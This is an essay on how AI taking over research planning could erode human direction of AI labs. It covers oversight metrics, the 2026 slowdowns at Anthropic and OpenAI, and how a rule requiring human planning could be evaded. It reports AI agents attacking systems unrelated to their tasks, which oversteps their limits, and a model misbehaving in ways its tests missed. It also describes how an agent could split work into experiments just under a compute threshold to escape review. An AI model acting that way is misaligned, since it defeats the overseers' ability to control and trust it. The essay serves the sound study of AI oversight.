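According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to educate its citizens and keep their cooperation. It also relies on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily. Kulveit and colleagues think people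 overlook how much the need for human work matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove the need for human direction one step at a time. A company that lets AI choose investments and suppliers can act faster than a rival with strict human oversight, so the rival comes under pressure to do the same. This can happen without any AI seeking power. Each system may do exactly what its users ask while the institution as a whole drifts away from what people want.

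Government institutions could look much the same from outside. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to recommend and write them, and to explain existing ones. Oversight boards might still meet but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this process could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, and even in extinction. They argue from incentives and historical comparisons, which can't establish how fast or how far the process would go.

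### The same argument for a laboratory

Kulveit and colleagues mention research only in passing, as a field where one could make similar arguments. The middle column of the table below gives their claims about society, and the right-hand column applies them to a laboratory.

| Step | Kulveit and colleagues on society | Application to a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Institutions respond to people partly because they need their work | The company needs researchers to choose experiments, so it has to listen to them |
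| Competition | Firms with strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give AI more authority | The company lets AI choose the next experiment |
| Skills | Firms and individuals invest less in skills that AI may soon replace | The company stops training new research planners |
| Outward form | Politicians still decide, but on advice from AI | Research leads still approve the plans, but AI writes them |
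| Drift | Institutions serve human interests less and less | Research follows whatever the AI planners favour or the score rewards |

The comparison works well for refusal. A researcher who thinks an experiment is dangerous can decline to design it, and a company that needs her has to take her refusal seriously. A company whose AI designs the experiments loses that check, much as a government with automated police would no longer need officers who might disobey.

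The argument is weaker for a laboratory's dependence on people in general, because a laboratory without human planners still needs customers, investors and permission from governments. These groups can all put pressure on it, but most know far less about the research than the planners did.

A laboratory can also take the planning back, at least at first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover isn't enough.

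Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is not entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In a laboratory, resistance would have to come mainly from the researchers, whose bargaining power is greatest while the company still needs their plans. By the time the loss of influence is obvious, the researchers may have little power left to oppose it.

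Colleagues could also compete with each other. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI in practice, predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. A research lead who studies every plan may fall behind a colleague who approves plans immediately and gets results sooner.

### Twelve minutes or 72 seconds

Suppose a research lead spends an eight-hour day reviewing experiments that AI agents propose. She has 12 minutes for each proposal if the agents send 40, but only 72 seconds if they send 400. Her formal authority is the same in both cases, since no experiment runs without her approval.

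She can look at the latest results, ask what else the agent considered and think of an objection in 12 minutes, but 72 seconds is only enough to read a summary and check what resources the proposal needs. For the failed training run, she would see that skipping the suspect data takes few resources, but she would hardly have time to consider whether the cause deserves a month of work.

She could instead read 40 of the 400 proposals carefully and approve the rest unread. Suppose one proposal in 20 is bad, and she always recognises a bad one in 12 minutes of reading. When there were 40 proposals, she stopped both of the bad ones. With 400 proposals, 20 are bad. If she picks her 40 at random, she stops two of the bad ones on average and approves the other 18. Her rejection rate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, and an outsider might conclude that the agents' plans have improved.

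Reviewing all 400 proposals properly would take 80 hours, or a full day's work for ten people. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents made one proposal a day, reviewing them at the same rate would take 750 full-time reviewers.

Not every proposal needs 12 minutes, though. The research lead could approve a general rule, such as one allowing any repeat run below a certain cost. If the rule covers 360 of the 400 proposals, she again has 12 minutes for each of the others. But a series of cheap runs could together take the research in a direction she never approved.

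Another AI could choose which proposals she sees. If the 40 it selects include 16 of the 20 bad ones, she stops 16 instead of two. But her influence would then depend on how well the AI's idea of a doubtful plan matches her own.

### Lost practice and forgotten alternatives

Gwern's point that supervisors lose their skill applies to research planning too, because an engineer who only approves tests never learns which of her own hunches were good. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. After a few years, the research lead might no longer be able to recognise a bad plan in 12 minutes.

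The decline could begin before AI can plan well. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *anticipatory disinvestment* for people's tendency to stop developing skills they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks AI will soon choose the experiments has less reason to learn to choose them, and a company has less reason to let a beginner run a project badly. The company then has fewer people who can plan, so it needs AI planners sooner. This is a prediction, and neither paper measures how quickly researchers lose the skill.

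People who stop planning also stop learning which options the planner rejected. An agent investigating the failed run might consider a lower learning rate, dismiss it after one noisy test, and propose removing the suspect data instead. An engineer who had made this choice herself would remember how weak the reason was, and would return to the learning rate if the jump came back. An engineer who approved only the final proposal might not know that the agent had considered a lower learning rate.

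Good records would help. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company could require every proposal to list the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. But someone would need time to read the list, and it could include only options the agent thought of.

### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight people actually achieve.

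In the example, the 400 proposals would take 80 hours to review, and the research lead has eight hours available. If meetings take up half her day, she reviews for four, leaving a gap of 76 hours. Hours are only a rough measure, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the plans achieves little however long she spends on them.

Automation could narrow the gap or widen it. Agents that write code leave researchers more time for review, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, faster agents produce more work to review, their results may be harder to understand, and the company may employ fewer researchers. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential.

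Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking these changes. Five seem most likely to reveal a loss of effective human direction over planning. The third column below shows how each could be used to detect that loss.

| Metric | What a company would record | Warning sign for planning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options or the recommendation, and how people oversaw it | People adopt nearly all recommendations without significant changes | Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
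| Researchers' time | Hours spent on designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output | Review time per plan keeps falling | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI's work, grouped by the kind of human review | Human review makes little difference to the number of defects | People may disagree about what counts as a defect |
| AI permission lists | Actions AI may take alone, and actions that need approval | The list requires approval, but other records show little review | Formal rules may differ from practice |
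| Oversight red-teaming | The share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | Reviewers approve plans that testers have deliberately spoiled | Tests may be unlike normal work |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. A permission list describes formal direction, but they note that the human approval it requires could be "perfunctory". Records of decisions and working time are evidence of effective direction. If the list requires approval for every large experiment, but reviewers spend 72 seconds on each and almost never change anything, their direction may have become a formality.

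Quick approvals and a low rejection rate could mean either that the plans are good or that reviewers aren't paying attention. Deliberately flawed plans help to tell which, because an attentive reviewer should reject them however good the other plans are. A company could also ask researchers to write down their own choice for a random sample of decisions before they see the AI's. This would show how often they disagree with the AI, and whether they still argue for their own choice after seeing the AI's.

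Most of these records would stay inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Many of the metrics also detect automation only after it has happened, and, like Anthropic's index, they might barely change if AI took over choosing the research direction.

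### Expectations at the CSET workshop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report concludes that human oversight would probably decline as AI took over more of the research, because people would have less time to review results and fewer results would be in a form they could follow. Even companies that disliked this would face competitive pressure to automate as fast as they could.

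This is expert judgement, not a measurement, and it predates the 2026 figures on automation. It suggests that people close to the companies take the pressure seriously. But the participants disagreed about how far automation would go, and Toner and colleagues describe four possible patterns.

- *Explosion:* AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement helps to produce the next, and human involvement and understanding fall towards zero.
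- *Fizzle:* AI also takes over more and more of the research, but improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off.
- *Amdahl's law:* AI cannot do some necessary tasks, such as developing new research programmes, so people stay closely involved and limit the pace.
- *Expanding pie:* progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central even if it is fast.

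In the fizzle pattern, which is easy to overlook, a company could hand most of its planning to AI and lose its human planners without getting the runaway progress it hoped for. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that people could lose influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement in advance. They arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing experiments, and finally strategy and leadership. There may be little evidence of progress on the top rung until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest tracking how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

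They also suggest comparing how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed mainly by people and to those designed mainly by AI. The comparison could show how far the company's leaders trust AI's research taste. An experiment that AI designed and a person approved in 72 seconds would count as the AI's in this comparison, but would appear as a human decision in an approval record.

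### What people could direct without planning

A board of directors can close a research programme, change its aim or dismiss the person who runs it, even though it doesn't choose the experiments. Nobody would normally say the board had lost control because managers do the planning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. On this view, people can give up the whole planning role and still direct the research effectively, because they decide what the planning is for.

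But a board relies on more than its right to decide. It can check the chief executive's account against reports from auditors and senior staff, and it can hire a replacement. Managers also have reputations to protect and laws to obey. In an automated laboratory, copies of one model might write the plans, report the results and check the reports. The comparison with a board therefore holds only if the laboratory has independent sources of information, another planner (human or AI) that it could switch to, and agents that accept a change of aim.

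Control of budgets and releases has a different advantage in that it requires few decisions. Suppose a committee reviews ten research programmes each quarter and spends a full day on each. If the agents run ten times as many experiments, the committee still has only ten programmes to consider. It also doesn't need to understand every experiment to cut off a programme's computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI both say people still set their research priorities. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a general framework in which people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

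This works only if the harm depends on a decision the committee makes. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so controlling releases may come too late. The committee also needs reports of problems that it can trust. Even then, it can stop a programme more easily than it can steer one, because cutting the budget for the failed training run would not determine which cause the agents investigate.

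The committee must also be able to bear the consequences of a refusal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect a weaker party by ensuring that the stronger one would lose a lot from conflict. These institutions last only while that loss stays large relative to what the AI can produce. By the same argument, control of chips and data centres preserves leverage over AI. A company's committee might have that leverage and still hesitate to use it if stopping the company's most productive programme would mean losing to a rival.

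A more optimistic reply is that AI could give people more influence than they have now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls "very rough", argues that people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent. If AI reliably pursued the right goals, handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control, and refusing to do so could be a serious mistake. The research lead might direct 400 experiments better than she once directed 40 if a good AI adviser picked out the proposals that matter, explained the rejected options and predicted the consequences of each choice.

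Chan and colleagues make an encouraging comparison with programming languages. Programmers no longer write a computer's basic instructions by hand, which lets them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. However, a programming language carries out what the programmer specified, while an AI research adviser often has to fill in parts of the aim that the researcher left open.

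The adviser therefore has to serve her aims, and she needs some way to check that it does. *Who's in Charge?* argues that deferring to AI can disempower people if it distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically their own, though deference is not harmful in itself. Kulveit and colleagues would add that good individual advisers are not enough. An adviser the company trained to meet quarterly targets could do its job perfectly and still leave the research lead with little say over the research.

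*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether people could respond to such problems as they emerge. A laboratory could do so only if it noticed the loss of direction in time and still had people able to plan. One way to keep that ability would be to have people plan one project in 20 without AI. If those projects produced a third as much as the others, the laboratory's output would fall by about 3%.

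## The slowdowns of 2026 as a test of competitive pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed or stopped part of their work in 2026, which is some evidence about whether a company will give up speed when its rivals might not. Neither did so to keep people in the planning role, but the slowdowns are still relevant because a company that refused every delay would be unlikely to accept the extra days that human planners take.

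In June, Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's essay on self-improvement that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

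Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always carry on. Yet by the end of the year both companies had slowed some of their work without waiting for the others.

### Where OpenAI's computing went

OpenAI's summer restrictions followed incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their tasks. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued, and most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safety and security measures.

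On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

The 17.2% rise in computing for other models could equal 85% of the Astra decline only if those models started with almost three times as much computing as Astra. Of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, about 25 were working on Astra before the new restrictions and about 10 afterwards. The number working on other models rose from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2%.

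The restriction did reduce work on the model it covered, but OpenAI's chips and researchers shifted to other work. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and matches what its researchers reported. The data cover one week and one kind of training. Keeping 98% of the chips busy may also have preserved less than 98% of the progress, since experiments on other models may be worth less.

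Competition is also only one possible reason for the shift. Idle chips are expensive, so a company without rivals would want to use them too. But the reason matters less than the shift for a rule on human planning. If a company had to use human planners for its most capable models, it could use AI planners on smaller models and later apply the results to the large ones.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said this came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, so by its own account it slowed down with no assurance that others would.

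### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He called this "pacing the frontier", which was also the name of an open letter from July. He wanted to give companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. He was now worried about how quickly AI was helping to build its successors and about the attacks that agents had carried out.

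His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators could publish their findings, subject to some limits for confidentiality and security.

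UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a news analysis in Chinese, describes the replies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk supported the idea. President Trump was sceptical, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if laboratories trained fewer models.

OpenAI later made the same commitment about evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for this but says evaluators have had less access than employees, because laboratories have trade secrets to protect. For example, Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment of the company.

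The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from late September, recommended that the rest of the industry take similar steps, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The accord is voluntary. An outside auditor or evaluator could in principle check who plans a laboratory's experiments, but only against a standard that somebody has already set.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

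On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers moved from work on the models' abilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

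A six-week pause in pretraining could be a real sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that was three months ahead would lose almost half its lead if its rivals carried on. Anthropic had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei thinks this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

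However, the sacrifice may be smaller than it looks. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so customers hardly noticed a gap, although the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights against theft, which could give a rival the result of all the company's work. A company that cared only about its lead might therefore also accept a six-week delay to prevent theft.

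Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. It still believes Anthropic rescheduled something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

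Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

Of all the measures, this rule comes closest to limiting who plans research. During the wait, the newest model may not choose or run experiments aimed at improving capabilities. But the previous model can still do both, and the rule doesn't require a person to take over.

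For the same reason, the wait may slow progress only a little. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. During a 60-day wait, the old model does the work that the new one would have done in 50 days, so the wait delays research by ten days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, waiting 60 days with every new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two. The figures depend on the forecasting model, but they show why delaying the use of a new system slows progress much less than halting research.

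In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14 days to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop.

### Why both companies asked for common rules

OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, the first of which concerns whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that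 laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Despite its title, the proposal limits how capable models may become, so a company could comply while AI planned all the research below the threshold.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from falling behind. One would expect companies to propose such standards if they were in a prisoner's dilemma like the two-laboratory game, where a binding agreement leaves both better off. The proposal is the best evidence from 2026 that the companies themselves feel competitive pressure, although it concerns the pace of progress and not the planning role.

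Companies could make the same request for other reasons. UA.News cites the editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down helps the labs because each improvement costs far more than the last, and investors would see a clearer path to profit if the companies spent less on the race. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. A company might also support a common rule because it expects to comply more cheaply than its rivals.

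The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because doing so may form an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, and Amodei has suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law. If the companies reach no agreement, the law may be part of the reason, along with the temptation to get ahead.

The measures differ in who took them, whether outsiders can check them and what they limit.

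| Measure | Who acts | Can outsiders verify it? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some reinforcement learning (July–August) | OpenAI alone | Only from OpenAI's own figures | Pace of training |
| Security restrictions on Astra (from August) | OpenAI alone | Only from OpenAI's own figures | Where one class of model may run |
| Pause in training and evaluation (September) | OpenAI alone | Largely on OpenAI's word | Pace of training |
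| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic first, then OpenAI | Partly, since evaluators can publish | Neither pace nor planning, but they could check both |
| White House accord (September) | Companies jointly and voluntarily | Depends on the access auditors get | Neither directly |
| Delayed pretraining (November–January) | Anthropic alone | Hardly, apart from legal disclosures | Pace of training |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | Evaluators could check which model did which work | Which AI may plan and run capability research, for two weeks |
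| 60 to 90-day wait | All leading companies, if Congress agrees | Regulators and evaluators could check | The same, for longer |
| Capability thresholds | All leading companies, if they agree | Difficult until they share a measure | Pace of progress |

Companies did sometimes give up speed on their own. They limited what they lost by continuing other research, and each decided for itself when to resume. None of them gave up AI planning permanently. A company that kept human planners would forgo the competitive gain from AI planning for as long as it kept them, whereas a six-week delay ends. The slowdowns count against the claim that no company can ever hold back, but they provide little evidence that a company would keep human planners for years.

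UA.News reports that Amodei considers a legal cap on the computing power companies may use to improve AI's capabilities, though he prefers safety thresholds. Such a cap could indirectly change the incentive to automate planning. Under a cap, as when chips are always busy, a faster planner would gain the company very little, but one that chooses better experiments would become more valuable. The best AI planner already used computing power more efficiently than the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, so a cap might encourage companies to use AI planners.

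### What a rule on human planning would have to specify

A law could instead directly require people to plan research. Wording such as "humans set the research direction" would be too vague, because Anthropic and OpenAI could both claim to comply today even though their agents re-plan within many tasks.

The rule would first have to specify which decisions it reserves for people, because the resulting slowdown varies enormously between them. In the worked example, requiring a human planner would slow the laboratory by about 4% for three-week training runs, but would make it almost four times slower for experiments that take a couple of hours. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to evade or lobby against a rule that covered every small experiment. Limiting the rule to the choice of problem and the largest commitments of computing would slow companies much less and would protect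 the choices where a wrong goal could do the most harm, but it would leave most re-planning to AI.

Even the cheaper rule leaves plenty of room for compliance in name only.

| What the rule must settle | How a company could comply in name only | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a research problem | A person assigns a problem so broad that agents choose the real questions within it | The assignment names a question and a test of success, and a new question needs a new assignment |
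| What counts as a human decision | A person approves the single plan that AI puts forward | Evaluators pick decisions at random and ask the person what the alternatives were |
| Which projects are large enough | Agents split a large project into many small experiments | The limit applies to the total computing used for one aim |
| Which research the rule covers | The company calls the work safety research, or moves it to an exempt model | The rule covers all models, and outsiders decide on exemptions |
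| What evidence the company must keep | It writes one account for the regulator and works from another | Evaluators see the records that staff and agents actually use |

An agent could defeat a size limit by splitting a project into smaller experiments. Suppose the law requires people to plan any experiment that uses more than 1,000 chip-hours. The agent could run 50 experiments of 900 chip-hours each, using the results of each to choose the next. It would direct 45,000 chip-hours of research without making any decision that the law reserves for people.

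The exemption for safety research would be especially hard to define. An agent that investigates the failed training run from the earlier example might prevent dangerous faults in later models, but it would also make those models cheaper to train. Tech Trenches makes the same criticism of Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the company itself draws the line between safety and capability research. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that much work could move to whichever side is less restricted.

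Human approval would be the hardest part to check, because people can approve plans without directing them. An evaluator can tell from computer logs whether a company used a new model during a 14-day wait. Under a human planning rule, an evaluator could tell from the logs who approved an experiment, but not whether that person had thought about it. Evaluators would need to interview researchers and understand the work, which requires access that laboratories have been reluctant to give.

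Written reports would help less. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi notes that Apollo Research wants governments to require companies to report how much of their research process they have automated. Such reports could show a regulator where people no longer plan the research. But in his comments on Amodei's essay, he doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for legal compliance and another that it actually follows.

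The rule would also need to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, as Favaro and Clark ask of a pause. For example, it could take effect when a company's models reach a given level on research tasks, and stop applying to a type of decision once independent tests show that AI planners accept changes to their goals. Those tests would have to last as long as the projects the AI would plan, because OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that its pre-deployment tests had missed.
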